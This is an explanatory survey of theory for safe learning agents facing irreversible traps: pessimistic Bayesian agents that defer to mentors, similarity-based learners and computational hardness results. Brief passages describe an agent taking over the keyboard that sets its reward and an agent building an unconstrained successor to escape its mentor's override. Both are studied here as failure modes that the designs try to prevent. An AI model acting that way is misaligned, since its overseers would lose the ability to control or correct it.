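# Computational and dimensional barriers to safe learning agents: Bayesian priors compared with smoothness assumptions

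## Traps, and the two kinds of assumption that let a learner avoid them

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns from experience how to act. At each time step, the agent observes a state (such as a robot's joint angles or a patient's test results), picks an action, receives a number called the reward, and moves to a new state. A policy is a rule that maps states to actions. The agent doesn't initially know how its environment responds, so it tries different actions and learns to favor those that lead to more reward.

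That method fails when some actions cause a catastrophe, meaning an error that no later behaviour can repair. Often the damage is a trap, a state or set of states with poor outcomes that the agent cannot leave. Because an agent that finds a trap by trial is already stuck in it, avoiding traps requires an assumption that lets the agent generalise from situations it has met to new ones. Theorists have mostly relied on two such assumptions. Prior-based learners assign probabilities to many possible descriptions of the world and reason from those, which in general takes more computation than is feasible. Regularity-based learners assume that similar states call for similar actions, and the number of examples they need grows exponentially with the number of measurements that describe a state.

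### Why the usual guarantees assume that errors are recoverable

Theorists usually grade a learner by its regret, which is how much less reward it collects than a reference policy would have. A typical guarantee is that regret grows more slowly than the number of time steps, T ("sublinear" regret). For instance, regret of √T comes to 100 after 10,000 steps, or 0.01 per step, and this average keeps falling as T grows.

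Trial and error can deliver this only if no single error loses too much reward. One way to ensure that is to reset the agent to a starting state at the end of each episode. Another is to assume that the agent can get from any state to any other. *Transfer in Reinforcement Learning via Regret Bounds for Learning Agents* (2022) states that the reason for this second assumption is to let the agent recover from a wrong action. With rewards between 0 and 1, the reward lost to a mistake is at most roughly equal to the diameter. The diameter is the expected number of steps the fastest policy takes between the two states that are hardest to connect, and a single trap makes it infinite.

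A less visible way to assume the problem away is to change the standard for judging the agent. Under "asymptotic optimality", the agent must eventually do as well as the best policy could from the agent's current situation. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, point out that an agent in a trap meets this standard, since nothing better is available to it. They also prove that an agent that is sure to become optimal in every computable environment has to keep trying everything. As a result, unless the true environment offers near-maximal reward forever, any given event will with probability 1 either happen or become permanently impossible for the agent to bring about. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up destroyed or incapacitated.

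Simulated robots show the same problem on a smaller scale. In *REVERSAL-BENCH*, Shaik and Venkataraman (2026) had a robot arm reposition objects on a table and moved the goals progressively closer to the edge. Without resets, the share of test runs that ended with the object irretrievably on the floor rose from 10% to 95%. With resets it stayed at zero, which is partly true by definition. A more informative comparison used a second table with a shelf under the edge, within the arm's reach. Objects went over the edge as often as before, but none was lost permanently.

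If the chance of falling into a trap at step t is ε_t, the chance of avoiding it for T steps is (1 − ε_1)(1 − ε_2)…(1 − ε_T). With a constant risk of one in a thousand, the chance of avoiding the trap is 37% over 1,000 steps and about one in 22,000 over 10,000. An agent that keeps exploring at a fixed rate near a trap will therefore eventually enter it.

### The Heaven or Hell problem

Without resets or guaranteed return routes, no learner can guarantee that it will avoid a trap, even with only two actions to choose from. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), and an early version appears in Hutter's *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000). The agent chooses between action 0 and action 1 on its first step. In one possible world, action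 1 brings reward 1 on every step forever and action 0 brings reward 0 forever. In the other, the rewards are swapped. The agent has no evidence about which world it is in before it chooses, and its later actions can't change the reward.

If the agent picks action 1 with probability p, its expected reward over T steps is pT in one world and (1 − p)T in the other. Its worst-case expected reward is highest when it flips a fair coin, which yields T/2, while an agent that knew which world it was in would collect T. Regret is therefore at least T/2 in one of the two worlds, and it grows in proportion to time. Neither a faster computer nor a better exploration scheme would help. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, adds that standard algorithms designed for sublinear regret over broad classes of environments do worse than guessing, because they explore at random at some stage and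 so eventually enter every trap they encounter.

Hutter's own response was to count the fatal choice as one wrong decision instead of T lost rewards, arguing that the agent had too little information to choose well. That seems a fair way to judge the agent's reasoning, but it doesn't help anyone who has to live with the outcome.

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) studies agents that may abstain for a reward of zero. This assumes that doing nothing is safe, which is true for some machines but not for a car on a motorway. An agent that abstains also doesn't learn what would have happened if it had acted. Liaw and Plaut prove that no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret if every input is far from familiar inputs.

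The agent lacks information from outside. An older benchmark with nearly the same name, HeavenHell, provides it. *Deep Transformer Q-Networks for Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the task as one where the agent can first walk to a "priest" who reveals which fork leads to heaven. HeavenHell also resets after each episode, so it tests memory more than safety, but the priest is an example of the outside help the agent needs.

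### Asking a mentor, and knowing when to ask

A mentor is a trusted human or policy that answers the agent's queries with the action it would take in the current state. From here on, regret is usually measured against the mentor, which need not be perfect. The agent's performance should approach the mentor's, and the number of queries should grow more slowly than T, so that the agent gradually stops needing supervision.

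A mentor alone does not make an agent both safe and self-sufficient. An agent that always asks for help never becomes self-sufficient, and one that never asks faces the Heaven or Hell problem again. Asking at random intervals also fails, because the one fatal state may occur between queries. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) proved that, in general, an algorithm whose number of queries grows more slowly than the time horizon T is nearly guaranteed to cause catastrophe in the worst case, even when the mentor avoids it with certainty. To ask rarely and stay safe, the agent has to recognise dangerous situations before it has seen what happens in them.

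In an invented example, a program chooses doses of a drug. It has given the full dose to 400 adults with healthy kidneys, and all of them benefited. Its next patient has kidneys that work at a quarter of normal strength. A senior physician is on call.

**Deciding with a prior.** A world-model is a hypothesis that gives the probability of each observation and reward after any history of actions. Our program entertains two. In model K the kidneys clear the drug, so a full dose will build up and kill this patient. In model H the liver clears it and the kidneys are irrelevant. The prior is the probability the agent gives each model before seeing any data, say 0.3 for K and 0.7 for H. Bayes' rule turns the prior into a posterior, the probability after seeing the data, by multiplying each model's prior by the probability that model gave to what actually happened and then rescaling so that the results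 sum to 1:

w(ν | h) ∝ w(ν) × (probability of the observations and rewards in history h under model ν)

Both models predicted 400 good outcomes equally well, so the posterior is still 0.3 and 0.7. The two models agreed about every earlier patient but disagree about this one, so the agent can tell that its experience has no bearing on the new case. A pessimistic Bayesian agent, which plans for the worst world-model it still finds plausible, would have strong reason to hand the decision over.

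The physician's answer is also evidence. Suppose the agent believes that physicians would halve the dose 95% of the time if K were true and 10% of the time if H were true. Then seeing a halved dose raises the probability of K from 0.3 to about 0.8. Kosoy's hypotheses work this way, since each describes both the environment and the advisor.

All of this depends on the prior including K. If it doesn't, the agent gives the full dose with complete confidence. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) argue in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* that, for an agent in the open world, no computationally feasible set of hypotheses can be expected to contain the exact truth. Making the prior broad enough to include the truth is what makes the calculation computationally demanding.

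The other kind of agent decides by similarity, without a theory of how kidneys work. It represents each patient as a list of numbers (age, weight and kidney function, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1). The length of this list is the state dimension n, here 3. The agent then measures the distance from the new patient to the nearest one it has asked about. If that distance is 0.02, it relies on what it has learned, but if the distance is 0.6, it asks.

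The assumption behind this is what Plaut and colleagues call local generalization. Write μ(s, a) for the probability of avoiding catastrophe when taking action a in state s, and π^m(s) for the mentor's action in s. Then for some constant L and any two states s and s′,

|μ(s, π^m(s)) − μ(s, π^m(s′))| ≤ L × (distance between s and s′)

Using the mentor's answer from a nearby state raises the risk by at most L times the distance. With L = 0.5, using an answer from 0.02 away adds at most one percentage point, while using one from 0.6 away could add up to thirty. This condition resembles the standard Lipschitz condition, which requires a function's value to change by at most L times the distance moved. Other methods measure similarity with a kernel, a function of two states that is typically larger the more alike they are. A Gaussian process uses a kernel to predict an unknown quantity from nearby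 data, with greater uncertainty where data are sparse.

The similarity-based agent also depends on prior knowledge, which is built into the choice of coordinates. Plaut and colleagues give the example of spots on an X-ray, where a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot probably carry similar cancer risk. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, an encoding that recorded size as a single number would violate the similarity assumption. They note that the agent doesn't need to know L or see the encoding, as long as it can obtain the distance to the nearest relevant query. The 2024 impossibility theorem holds even with local generalization, so avoiding it also requires a limit on how complex the mentor's policy can be.

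### Total risk and average risk

Sublinear regret is the wrong target when mistakes can be catastrophic, because average regret can fall to zero even if the agent does harm for thousands of episodes first. Steier (2026), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, observes that a clinical trial cannot keep assigning patients to a harmful treatment for that long while an algorithm converges.

Two hypothetical dosing agents will each treat T patients. Agent A kills a patient with probability 1/√T per dose, and agent B with probability 1/(T√T). For T = 10,000, that is 1% per dose for A and one in a million for B. Both death rates per dose go to zero as T grows. But A's chance of treating all 10,000 patients without a death is effectively zero, and this chance falls further as T grows. B's total chance of causing a death is about 1% for T = 10,000 and shrinks towards zero as T grows.

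Safety therefore requires "subconstant" regret, meaning that total regret, not just average regret, must go to zero as the horizon T grows. Risk accumulates within any one deployment, but this limit compares deployments of different planned lengths. An agent that knows it will treat a million patients asks for help at lower levels of risk, from the first day, than one that will treat a thousand. Sublinear regret remains a sensible goal for ordinary reward, where losing a point has no further consequences.

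### Two kinds of obstacle

An agent can fail because it lacks information or because it cannot process the information it has. In Heaven or Hell, the only problem is missing information, which theorists call a statistical obstacle.

In *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Reinforcement Learning*, Kane, Lovett and colleagues (2022) studied environments in which the value of the best policy is a weighted sum of d known features. Earlier work had shown that a number of samples polynomial in d is enough to determine a good policy. Kane and colleagues proved that no algorithm can reliably find one in polynomial time unless NP = RP, which few complexity theorists expect. Their proof turns a logic puzzle into an environment. Each state is a candidate solution, each action changes one variable in a clause that the candidate violates, and the large reward is at the puzzle's only solution. An agent that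 reliably found the reward quickly would also solve the puzzle quickly, and no fast method for such puzzles is thought to exist.

Prior-based learners face a mainly computational obstacle. The prior and the history determine the correct posterior, but computing it and then planning with it is infeasible for any rich set of world-models. Regularity-based learners have an easier calculation, since they only compare distances, but they run short of data. If each coordinate needs just ten distinguishable levels, three coordinates make 1,000 kinds of patient and twenty make 10^20, which is far more queries than any physician will answer. A faster processor doesn't directly help with this dimensional barrier, because it is statistical.

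Practical systems rely on approximations. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, acknowledge that their Bayesian agent is intractable and hope that workable approximations will preserve its safety results "in practice, or perhaps even in theory". For a regularity-based learner, the hope is that real states vary in far fewer directions than their raw description suggests, so that a compressed description is enough. The question is which of these barriers approximation can remove, and whether the safety guarantee survives when it does.

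The dosing program shows why the second half of that question is hard. Trimming the prior to its single most probable world-model removes K. Compressing the patient record to the measurements that varied most among the first 400 patients removes kidney function, which hardly varied among them. In either case, the program gives the full dose without asking.

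## The case for priors: Bayesian agents that assume the worst

With unlimited computing power, the dosing program would not need to trim its prior and could keep every world-model it can describe, including K. Researchers who favour prior-based learners therefore regard the safety problem as largely solved in principle, with computation as the remaining obstacle. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which proposes a cautious system named Scientist AI, sets the goal that the risk of losing control of a system should fall as its computing power grows. Such a system would stay suitably uncertain about how the world works and act conservatively as a result. Building it requires advances in efficient Bayesian machine learning.

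The best support for this view comes from theorems about idealised agents.

### Planning for the worst plausible world

Cohen and Hutter assume very little about the environment. It may depend on the agent's entire history, change over time and contain traps. The true environment, μ, only has to belong to a countable set of world-models (one whose members can be put in a numbered list), each with a prior weight above zero. This set can be broad enough to include every world-model whose probabilities a computer program can approximate from below.

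At each time step the agent updates the weights by Bayes' rule and ranks the world-models from most to least probable. It goes down the ranking, adding models to a set until their combined weight exceeds a fixed share β of its belief. For each policy, it works out the expected future reward in every model in the set, counting later rewards for less and scaling the total to lie between 0 and 1. It then follows the policy whose lowest value is highest:

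π^β = argmax_π min_{ν ∈ M^β} V_ν^π(h)

Here h is the history so far, M^β is the set of top models, and V_ν^π(h) is the value of policy π in model ν. The table below applies the rule to the patient with weak kidneys, using invented values.

| Choice | Value under H (weight 0.7) | Value under K (weight 0.3) | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full dose | 0.9 | 0 | 0.63 | 0 |
| Half dose | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.59 | 0.5 |

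An ordinary Bayesian agent maximises the average and gives the full dose. So does a pessimistic agent with β = 0.6, because H alone covers 70% of its belief. With β = 0.75, the agent needs both models to reach the required share, so it compares the worst cases and gives the half dose. Infra-Bayesianism, a generalisation of Bayesian reasoning, uses the same maximin rule. Aryal and colleagues explain that its set of hypotheses can represent ambiguity that an agent should not average away, whereas Cohen and Hutter build their set from ordinary posterior weights.

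Pessimism discourages exploration, so the agent also needs a way to learn from the mentor. It keeps a second list, of possible mentor policies, and updates their weights whenever it sees the mentor act. Before each action, it draws one world-model and one mentor policy at random, in proportion to their weights, and computes the value that policy would achieve in that model. If this value exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random positive amount, the agent defers to the mentor, who chooses the action. In the dosing example, the agent might draw H and a physician who gives full doses, which yields a value of 0.9, compared with the agent's worst-case value of 0.5. If the random amount is uniform between 0 and 2, the agent then defers with probability 0.2. As the plausible models come to agree, the difference between the two values tends to shrink and the agent defers less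 often.

The agent also defers whenever its best policy has a worst-case value of zero. This rule handles the Heaven or Hell problem. If the two possible worlds have equal weight and β is above one half, both actions have a worst-case value of zero, so the agent leaves its first decision to the mentor. But if the agent starts out 90% sure of one world and β is 0.8, it ignores the other world and risks acting without the mentor.

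### Why the agent respects precedent

An event E, in Cohen and Hutter's sense, is a set of histories that each end in an action, such as every history in which someone has just given a lethal dose. Nobody has to write the set down. The theorem is that, with probability at least

1 − (1 − β) / (c_E w(μ)),

the agent never causes E for the first time at any point in its life. Either the mentor takes the action that brings E about, or E never happens. The constant c_E depends on the event.

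The proof uses a hypothetical world-model, μ_E, that matches the true world-model μ until E happens and then gives zero reward forever. A program for μ_E is a program for μ that also checks at each step whether E has occurred. Cohen and Hutter include every world-model within some limit on running time and memory on the agent's list, so μ_E is on the list too if the check is quick enough to fit within that limit. The constant c_E is the ratio of the prior weights, w(μ_E)/w(μ).

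Until E happens, μ and μ_E give the same probability to everything the agent observes, so the weight of μ_E stays at exactly c_E times the weight of μ. The weight of μ can itself fall through bad luck, but it rarely falls far. Its inverse never rises on average, and a positive quantity with that property has at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of ever growing a thousandfold. The chance that the weight of μ ever falls to a thousandth of its prior value is therefore also at most one in a thousand.

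The models that the agent leaves out of its set have a combined weight below 1 − β, so μ_E must be in the set as long as it has at least that weight. Any plan whose next action causes E then has a worst-case value of zero. The agent chooses another plan if one has a positive worst-case value, and otherwise defers. So the agent can cause E for the first time only if the weight of μ_E has dropped below 1 − β, and by the share-price argument, the probability of that is at most (1 − β)/(c_E w(μ)).

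Since c_E w(μ) equals w(μ_E), the strength of the guarantee depends on β and the rival's prior weight. If w(μ) is one in a million and c_E is one in a thousand, a 99% guarantee requires 1 − β to be 10^−11. The agent must then plan for the worst of the models that make up all but a hundred-billionth of its belief. Cohen and Hutter point out that the mentor could act alone for a while first, and the agent could then use the resulting posterior, which would probably favour μ much more, as its prior.

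Almost every moment of a long life is new in some respect, so an agent that avoided all new events could do nothing. The pessimistic agent can act because more complicated events generally have a smaller c_E. At a given β, it avoids simple new events and may ignore contrived ones. In an informal summary, Michael Cohen gives the example of the event that everyone is probably about to die. To protect against it, designers would need an upper limit on how hard the event is to compute, but not a formal definition of it.

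The theorem covers only actions that complete E immediately. Taking an action that will probably lead to E a year later is itself an event, and the theorem can cover that event too, but recognising it may take much more computation than recognising E, possibly more than the limit on the agent's world-models allows. This matters for a drug that takes weeks to build up.

Pessimism may also help prevent an agent from seizing control of its own reward, a failure that is hard to specify in advance. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* compares this to a bear that learns tricks for fish as a cub and, once grown, takes the fish. Cohen and Hutter imagine an agent with two hypotheses, one that its reward depends on how satisfied its operators are and the other that it depends on what someone types at a certain keyboard. An ordinary Bayesian agent would gain from taking over the keyboard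 to see which is right. A pessimistic agent that keeps both hypotheses in its set expects little reward from this, since the operators would be dissatisfied. Cohen and Hutter offer this as a motivation for pessimism and say they have not settled the matter.

### What holds only in the limit

The safety theorem applies from the first time step, but Cohen and Hutter's performance results are asymptotic. With probability 1, any shortfall of the agent's policy relative to the mentor's tends to zero, as does the probability of a query. Neither result bounds how long this takes. With a query probability of 1/t, for example, the agent would query the mentor about 14 times in its first million steps and would never stop entirely. The comparison with the mentor also starts from the agent's current situation, so an agent already in a trap could satisfy it, as with asymptotic optimality, and only the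 safety theorem protects against traps.

The agent can outperform its mentor. In one example, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between an action worth 1 and an action worth 1/2. At any β below 1, the agent ends up choosing the better action more than half the time.

It is less clear how much an agent could achieve if it were pessimistic enough to be safe. In the informal summary, Cohen admits to not knowing. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, commenting on the summary, doubts that one method can be both cautious enough to rule out every catastrophe and useful enough to replace other techniques.

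*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) measures this drawback on a problem small enough to calculate exactly. Its guardrail checks one proposed action at a time. It considers every theory with enough posterior weight, takes the highest probability of harm that any of them gives, and rejects the action if that probability exceeds a threshold. A parameter α sets how much weight a theory needs relative to those ranked above it. If α is less than δ times the prior weight of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the guardrail never underestimates the risk.

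The test was a slot machine with ten arms that explodes if it pays out too much. The agent started with 1,024 equally likely theories about the payouts, so a 95% guarantee needs α to be below about 0.00005. With α close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With α close to 1, it died often. The agent could already calculate its posterior exactly, so a faster computer would not have helped. This counts against the view that only computation is missing. However, the test had no mentor, and Bengio and colleagues suggest that a mentor's demonstrations could reduce the overcaution.

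### An imagined punishment

The Golden Handcuffs agent, a 2026 design, maximises expected value instead of worst-case value, but its prior allows for a reward of −L, where L is a large number that the designer chooses. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1. The prior covers every environment that a program can approximate from below, and an environment whose description takes ℓ bits has weight 2^−ℓ. Whenever the best value the agent can expect falls to −1 or lower, a mentor takes over.

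For instance, the agent might give a probability of one in a thousand to worlds that will pay −L from now on. With L = 2,000, its expected value is at most 0.999 × 1 − 0.001 × 2,000 = −1.001, so it yields. This becomes rare with experience, because each step without punishment is evidence against the worlds that predicted it. Over the agent's whole life, the expected number of steps on which the override applies is at most

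(L / (1 − γ)) × ln(1/w(μ)),

where γ is the discount factor, the weight of each step's reward relative to the step before.

The safety result relies on rival models similar to μ_E. Adding "after E, the reward is −L forever" to a description of the world takes about K(E) extra bits, where K(E) is the length of the shortest program that recognises E. If L is at least 2^(K(E)+C), for a fixed constant C, the agent's own optimising policy does not trigger E until a mentor has. Unlike the precedent theorem, this result holds with certainty and does not involve w(μ). It also extends to repeated events. If L is a thousand times larger than required, the agent leaves at least the first 36 occurrences of E to its mentors.

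To perform as well as its mentors, the agent has to observe the results of their policies. At time step t, it begins a mentor rollout with probability t^(−1/3). A randomly chosen mentor then takes control for a period whose length grows with ln t. With γ = 0.9, rollouts take up at most about 35% of the first million steps and 5% of the first billion.

Theorem 1, the performance result, concerns squared shortfalls. At each step, take the value of the best mentor's policy from the current history, subtract the value of the agent's policy, and square the difference if it is positive. The expected sum of these squares over T steps is at most a total of five terms, including

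T^(2/3) ln T / (4(1 − γ)) and (4(L + 2)² / p²) × T^(2/3) × ln(1/w(μ)).

Here p is the smallest probability with which a rollout picks any of the mentors in the comparison. For any ε > 0, the expected number of steps on which the agent falls short by at least ε grows more slowly than T^(2/3+ε). Squaring shrinks small losses, so a shortfall of 0.1 counts as 0.01. The same theorem gives a total unsquared shortfall of order T^(5/6), ignoring logarithms, which is still sublinear.

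These performance bounds depend on the weight w(μ) of the true environment μ only through its logarithm. If μ takes ℓ bits to describe, ln(1/w(μ)) is about 0.69ℓ, so a description ten times as long makes this term ten times as large. Cohen and Hutter's safety theorem contains 1/w(μ) itself, so the same change would raise that factor to the tenth power.

The choice of L is a harder problem. Safety requires a large L, but three of the five terms in the performance bound grow with L² and a fourth grows with L³. Even L = 2^20, about a million, is enough only for events with K(E) + C of at most 20 bits. At that value, one of the five terms, 6(L + 1)²T^(2/3), stays above T until T passes 10^38. The squared shortfalls over T steps can't add up to more than T, so the bound is uninformative until then. The agent might do far better than the bound, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this on any realistic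 timescale.

The design has other limitations. The override treats good and bad novelties alike, so it can block an achievement beyond the mentors' abilities as well as a disaster. The design also depends on mentors never causing the bad event, even though a mentor may take over in a situation that other policies created. Finally, the agent might build a successor that has no override, and a mentor who then took over the original agent might be unable to stop the successor.

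### A regret bound for a finite list

Kosoy limits the agent to N hypotheses and proves a regret bound against the best possible policy, not just the mentor's. Each hypothesis describes both an environment with finitely many states and the advisor, Kosoy's term for the mentor. The advisor must never enter a trap and must take a best long-term action with probability above ε in every state. Where no action is dangerous, even an advisor that chooses at random meets these conditions, so an agent that always delegated to it might never do well.

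The agent divides time into intervals, and at the start of each one it draws a hypothesis at random, with probability proportional to its current weight, and plans to follow the best policy for it. Before each action, the agent checks whether any surviving hypothesis implies that the advisor would never take that action in the current state. If so, the action might lead into a trap, so the agent delegates to the advisor. In the dosing example, if K implies that the physician would never give this patient a full dose, the program won't give one on its own while K survives.

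The agent discards any hypothesis whose weight falls below a threshold η. This lets it take small risks instead of delegating forever because of remote possibilities. The probability that it ever discards the true hypothesis is at most η(N − 1), and as long as it hasn't, it takes no action that enters a trap.

The agent delegates few times because each delegation is informative. It delegates only when the surviving hypotheses disagree about what the advisor might do, so seeing the advisor's choice yields, on average, an amount of information at least proportional to ηε. Identifying one of N equally likely hypotheses takes ln N units of information, so the expected number of delegations is at most proportional to ln N/(ηε).

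When the planning horizon is long enough, with η and the interval length adjusted to it, average regret per step is at most a constant times

(N^6 × ln N × (1/ε + |A|) × (t̄ + 1))^(1/4) × (1 − γ)^(1/4),

where |A| is the number of actions and t̄ measures how costly a non-fatal error can be. The horizon is roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps. If it grows from 10,000 steps to 100 million, the last factor falls from 0.1 to 0.01, while the bound on delegations grows only about tenfold. Because η also shrinks as the horizon grows, so does the total chance of ever entering a trap, as safety requires.

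This bound holds for finite horizons, unlike Cohen and Hutter's performance results, but it grows quickly with the number of hypotheses, N. Twenty unknown yes-or-no facts make about a million hypotheses, which makes the factor N^(6/4) about a billion.

### No dimension in the bounds, but a prior to choose

None of these bounds contains the state dimension n, and Kosoy's doesn't contain the number of states either. If the dosing program recorded twenty measurements per patient instead of three, the formulas would stay the same, with no term for the 10^20 kinds of patient that are too many for a similarity-based learner. This is the strongest point in favour of priors, although the bounds can still depend on dimension indirectly, through ln(1/w(μ)).

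Even with unlimited computation, someone would still have to choose the prior. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes how a "dogmatic prior" can affect AIXI, Hutter's ideal Bayesian agent with a prior over an extremely broad class of environments. Such a prior gives heavy weight to the belief that departing from some arbitrary policy brings zero reward forever. If that policy earns a tolerable reward in the real environment, AIXI follows it permanently, even if a much better one exists. The world-models that cause this resemble μ_E, so the kind of world-model that keeps a pessimistic agent safe can also leave an agent stuck. A mentor helps because the pessimistic agent is guaranteed to at least approach the mentor's performance, but it isn't guaranteed to exceed it.

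Cohen and Hutter give an algorithm that approximates their agent but is tractable only for very simple classes of world-models. They expect pessimistic agents to benefit from any good heuristics that researchers find for Bayesian reasoning. Cohen's informal summary suggests replacing the minimum over world-models with an adversary, which would search for a simple model that fits past observations but predicts a bad outcome for the agent's plan. Cohen also concedes that the most powerful heuristics will probably amount to using the best available AI in place of proper Bayesian reasoning, and that such approximations might ruin the safety results.

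The Golden Handcuffs agent is not computable, and no program can determine in every case whether its override condition holds. Some recent work suggests that deep neural networks succeed because they approximate ideal Bayesian prediction. If so, engineers may be able to adapt existing machine learning methods to the design. Computable versions and experiments remain future work.

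## Why exact Bayesian and worst-case planning cannot be computed

Before every action, the pessimistic agent must compute the probability of each world-model, search possible futures, and find the worst case among the models it still considers plausible. Each task is infeasible in general. They need separate treatment because an approximation that makes one tractable can leave the other two as hard as before.

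### The cost of the posterior

The broadest prior in this literature is Solomonoff's. It gives a string of observations x the weight

M(x) = Σ 2^−|p|, summed over all programs p whose output begins with x,

where |p| is the length of the program in bits. Calculating this sum exactly would require knowing which programs will ever print x, and no algorithm can determine that in every case, since some programs run forever without printing anything more. A computer can run all programs in parallel and add 2^−|p| whenever one of them prints x. The running total climbs towards M(x), but nothing shows how far it still has to go.

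Predictions are even harder to compute, because the probability of the next observation is a ratio of two such totals, so its estimate can both rise and fall as the computation runs. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, call such quantities limit computable. This means a program can produce estimates that eventually converge on the right answer, but there is in general no way to compute how close they are.

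They also prove that no program can compute the actions of the ideal agent AIXI. Suppose one could. Then an environment could run that program, give no reward as long as the agent did what the program predicted, and give full reward forever once the agent did anything else. This environment is itself computable, so it has some weight w in AIXI's prior. Since it assigns probability 1 to everything the agent sees, its weight never falls below w, and AIXI must always value a deviation at w or more. But AIXI would also learn that following the program earns nothing, and its estimate of the reward for doing so would eventually drop below w. It would then deviate, which contradicts the assumption that the program computes its actions.

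Accepting slightly suboptimal actions helps only partly. Leike and Hutter construct a version of AIXI that comes within any chosen margin of optimal and is limit computable, but still not computable in general. If the agent already knows the environment, a program can compute near-optimal actions, so the incomputability comes from learning over all programs rather than from looking ahead. Cohen and Hutter's safety theorem uses world-models with limited running time and memory, which removes this obstacle but not the ones below.

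Exact Bayesian inference can be hard even in finite problems. A Bayesian network describes a set of variables by specifying how the probability of each one depends on a few others. Such a network can start with fair coin flips and compute whether they satisfy a logical formula. The formula has a positive probability of being true exactly when some combination of flips satisfies it, so calculating that probability also determines whether the formula has a solution. Determining whether a formula has a solution is NP-complete, which means that a proposed solution is easy to check and that a fast general method for this problem would yield one for every other problem with easily checked solutions. Calculating probabilities in a Bayesian network is therefore NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as all of those problems, as Cooper proved in 1990.

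Dagum and Luby showed in 1993 that guaranteed approximations are NP-hard too, even very rough ones. Suppose a method could estimate any conditional probability with an error below 0.5. We could use it to estimate the probability that the first flip is heads, given that the formula is true. If the estimate is 0.5 or more, the real probability is above zero, so a solution with heads exists. If the estimate is lower, the real probability is below 1, so a solution with tails exists. We then fix the first flip to match and repeat the process for the next one. After n estimates, the fixed flips form a solution if there is one.

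### The cost of looking ahead

Even if the agent were given its posterior, it would still have to plan, usually without seeing everything that matters. The standard model for this is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the agent receives observations that give only partial information about the current state. Its plan has to specify an action for each sequence of observations it might receive. With two possible observations per step, there are more than a million such sequences after 20 steps.

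Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed in 1987 that deciding whether some policy for a POMDP reaches a given expected reward over a fixed number of steps is PSPACE-complete. *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* (Brice, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) starts from this result. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with an amount of memory that grows polynomially with the size of the problem, however long it takes. It includes all of NP, and the PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in it. If rewards continue forever, no algorithm can answer the question in every case, even with discounting. Discounting does let a planner get within any chosen margin of the best value by ignoring rewards far enough in the future.

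When the agent knows the model and sees the whole state, planning takes only polynomial time. A Bayesian agent rarely gets this benefit, because even if it sees the whole state, it doesn't know which world-model is true, and the true model's identity acts as a hidden part of the state. Leike and Hutter note that planning remains PSPACE-complete even if actions never change the hidden part. In the dosing example, the hidden part is whether the kidneys or the liver clear the drug. No dose changes this, but the agent's plans have to allow for both possibilities and for what each patient's reaction would reveal.

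Planning can remain hard even when the agent sometimes sees the full state. *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs* (Bovy, Probine and colleagues, 2026) shows that planning with a single known model is NP-complete if the agent sees either the full state or nothing at each step. If the agent can also receive partial clues, the problem is PSPACE-hard, even when every state has some chance of being fully revealed. The proof starts from a hard POMDP and reveals the state half the time. The agent still has a small chance of never seeing the full state, and a perfect plan has to cover that case.

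### The cost of the worst case

Robust planning looks for the policy with the highest worst-case value over a set of models, called the uncertainty set. In the standard version, an adversary picks one model from the set at the start and must keep it. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) credits Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem with proving in 2013 that finding this policy is NP-hard for general uncertainty sets, even convex ones (sets that contain every weighted average of their members).

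Computing the worst case can be NP-hard even for a single fixed policy. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) presents a proof that can be described using towns joined by one-way roads. A traveller starts at home, has no decisions to make, and earns a reward of 1 for every step spent at home. The adversary sets the probability of taking each road. For each town, the probabilities of the roads leaving it must add up to 1, as must those of the roads entering it.

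The adversary wants to keep the traveller away from home. With m towns, the second rule limits the average time between visits home to m steps, so the total discounted reward is at least 1/(1 − γ^m). The adversary can reach this minimum only if the roads allow a round trip that visits every town exactly once. With ten towns and γ = 0.9, the worst case is 1.54 if such a trip exists and higher otherwise. Deciding whether one exists is NP-complete, so calculating the worst case is NP-hard. The rule about incoming roads creates the difficulty because it stops the adversary from dealing with each town separately.

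Cohen and Hutter's agent compares a finite list of models, which is closer to the problem that Brice and colleagues study. Brice and colleagues prove that finding the best policy for the worst of n fixed POMDPs is PSPACE-complete, even approximately. Planning in one POMDP is also PSPACE-complete, so by this measure planning for the worst case adds little difficulty when states are partly hidden. It adds much more when states are fully visible, where Bovy and colleagues report that going from one known model to several possible ones takes the problem from polynomial time to PSPACE-complete.

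The NP and PSPACE results are conditional, unlike the incomputability of AIXI. They show that a fast algorithm for one of these problems could be used to solve a huge range of others. Grand-Clément writes in notes dated November 2026 that NP-hard problems are widely regarded as difficult.

### The size of a single decision

Cohen and Hutter's Appendix B gives an algorithm for choosing one action. It first finds the plausible world-models by going through an infinite list of models in order of prior weight and multiplying each model's prior by the probability that the model gave to the history. The algorithm can't add up infinitely many products, so it tracks the total prior weight of the unchecked models, which limits how much they could contribute. It stops once the best models it has found are sure to cover more than the share β of the posterior.

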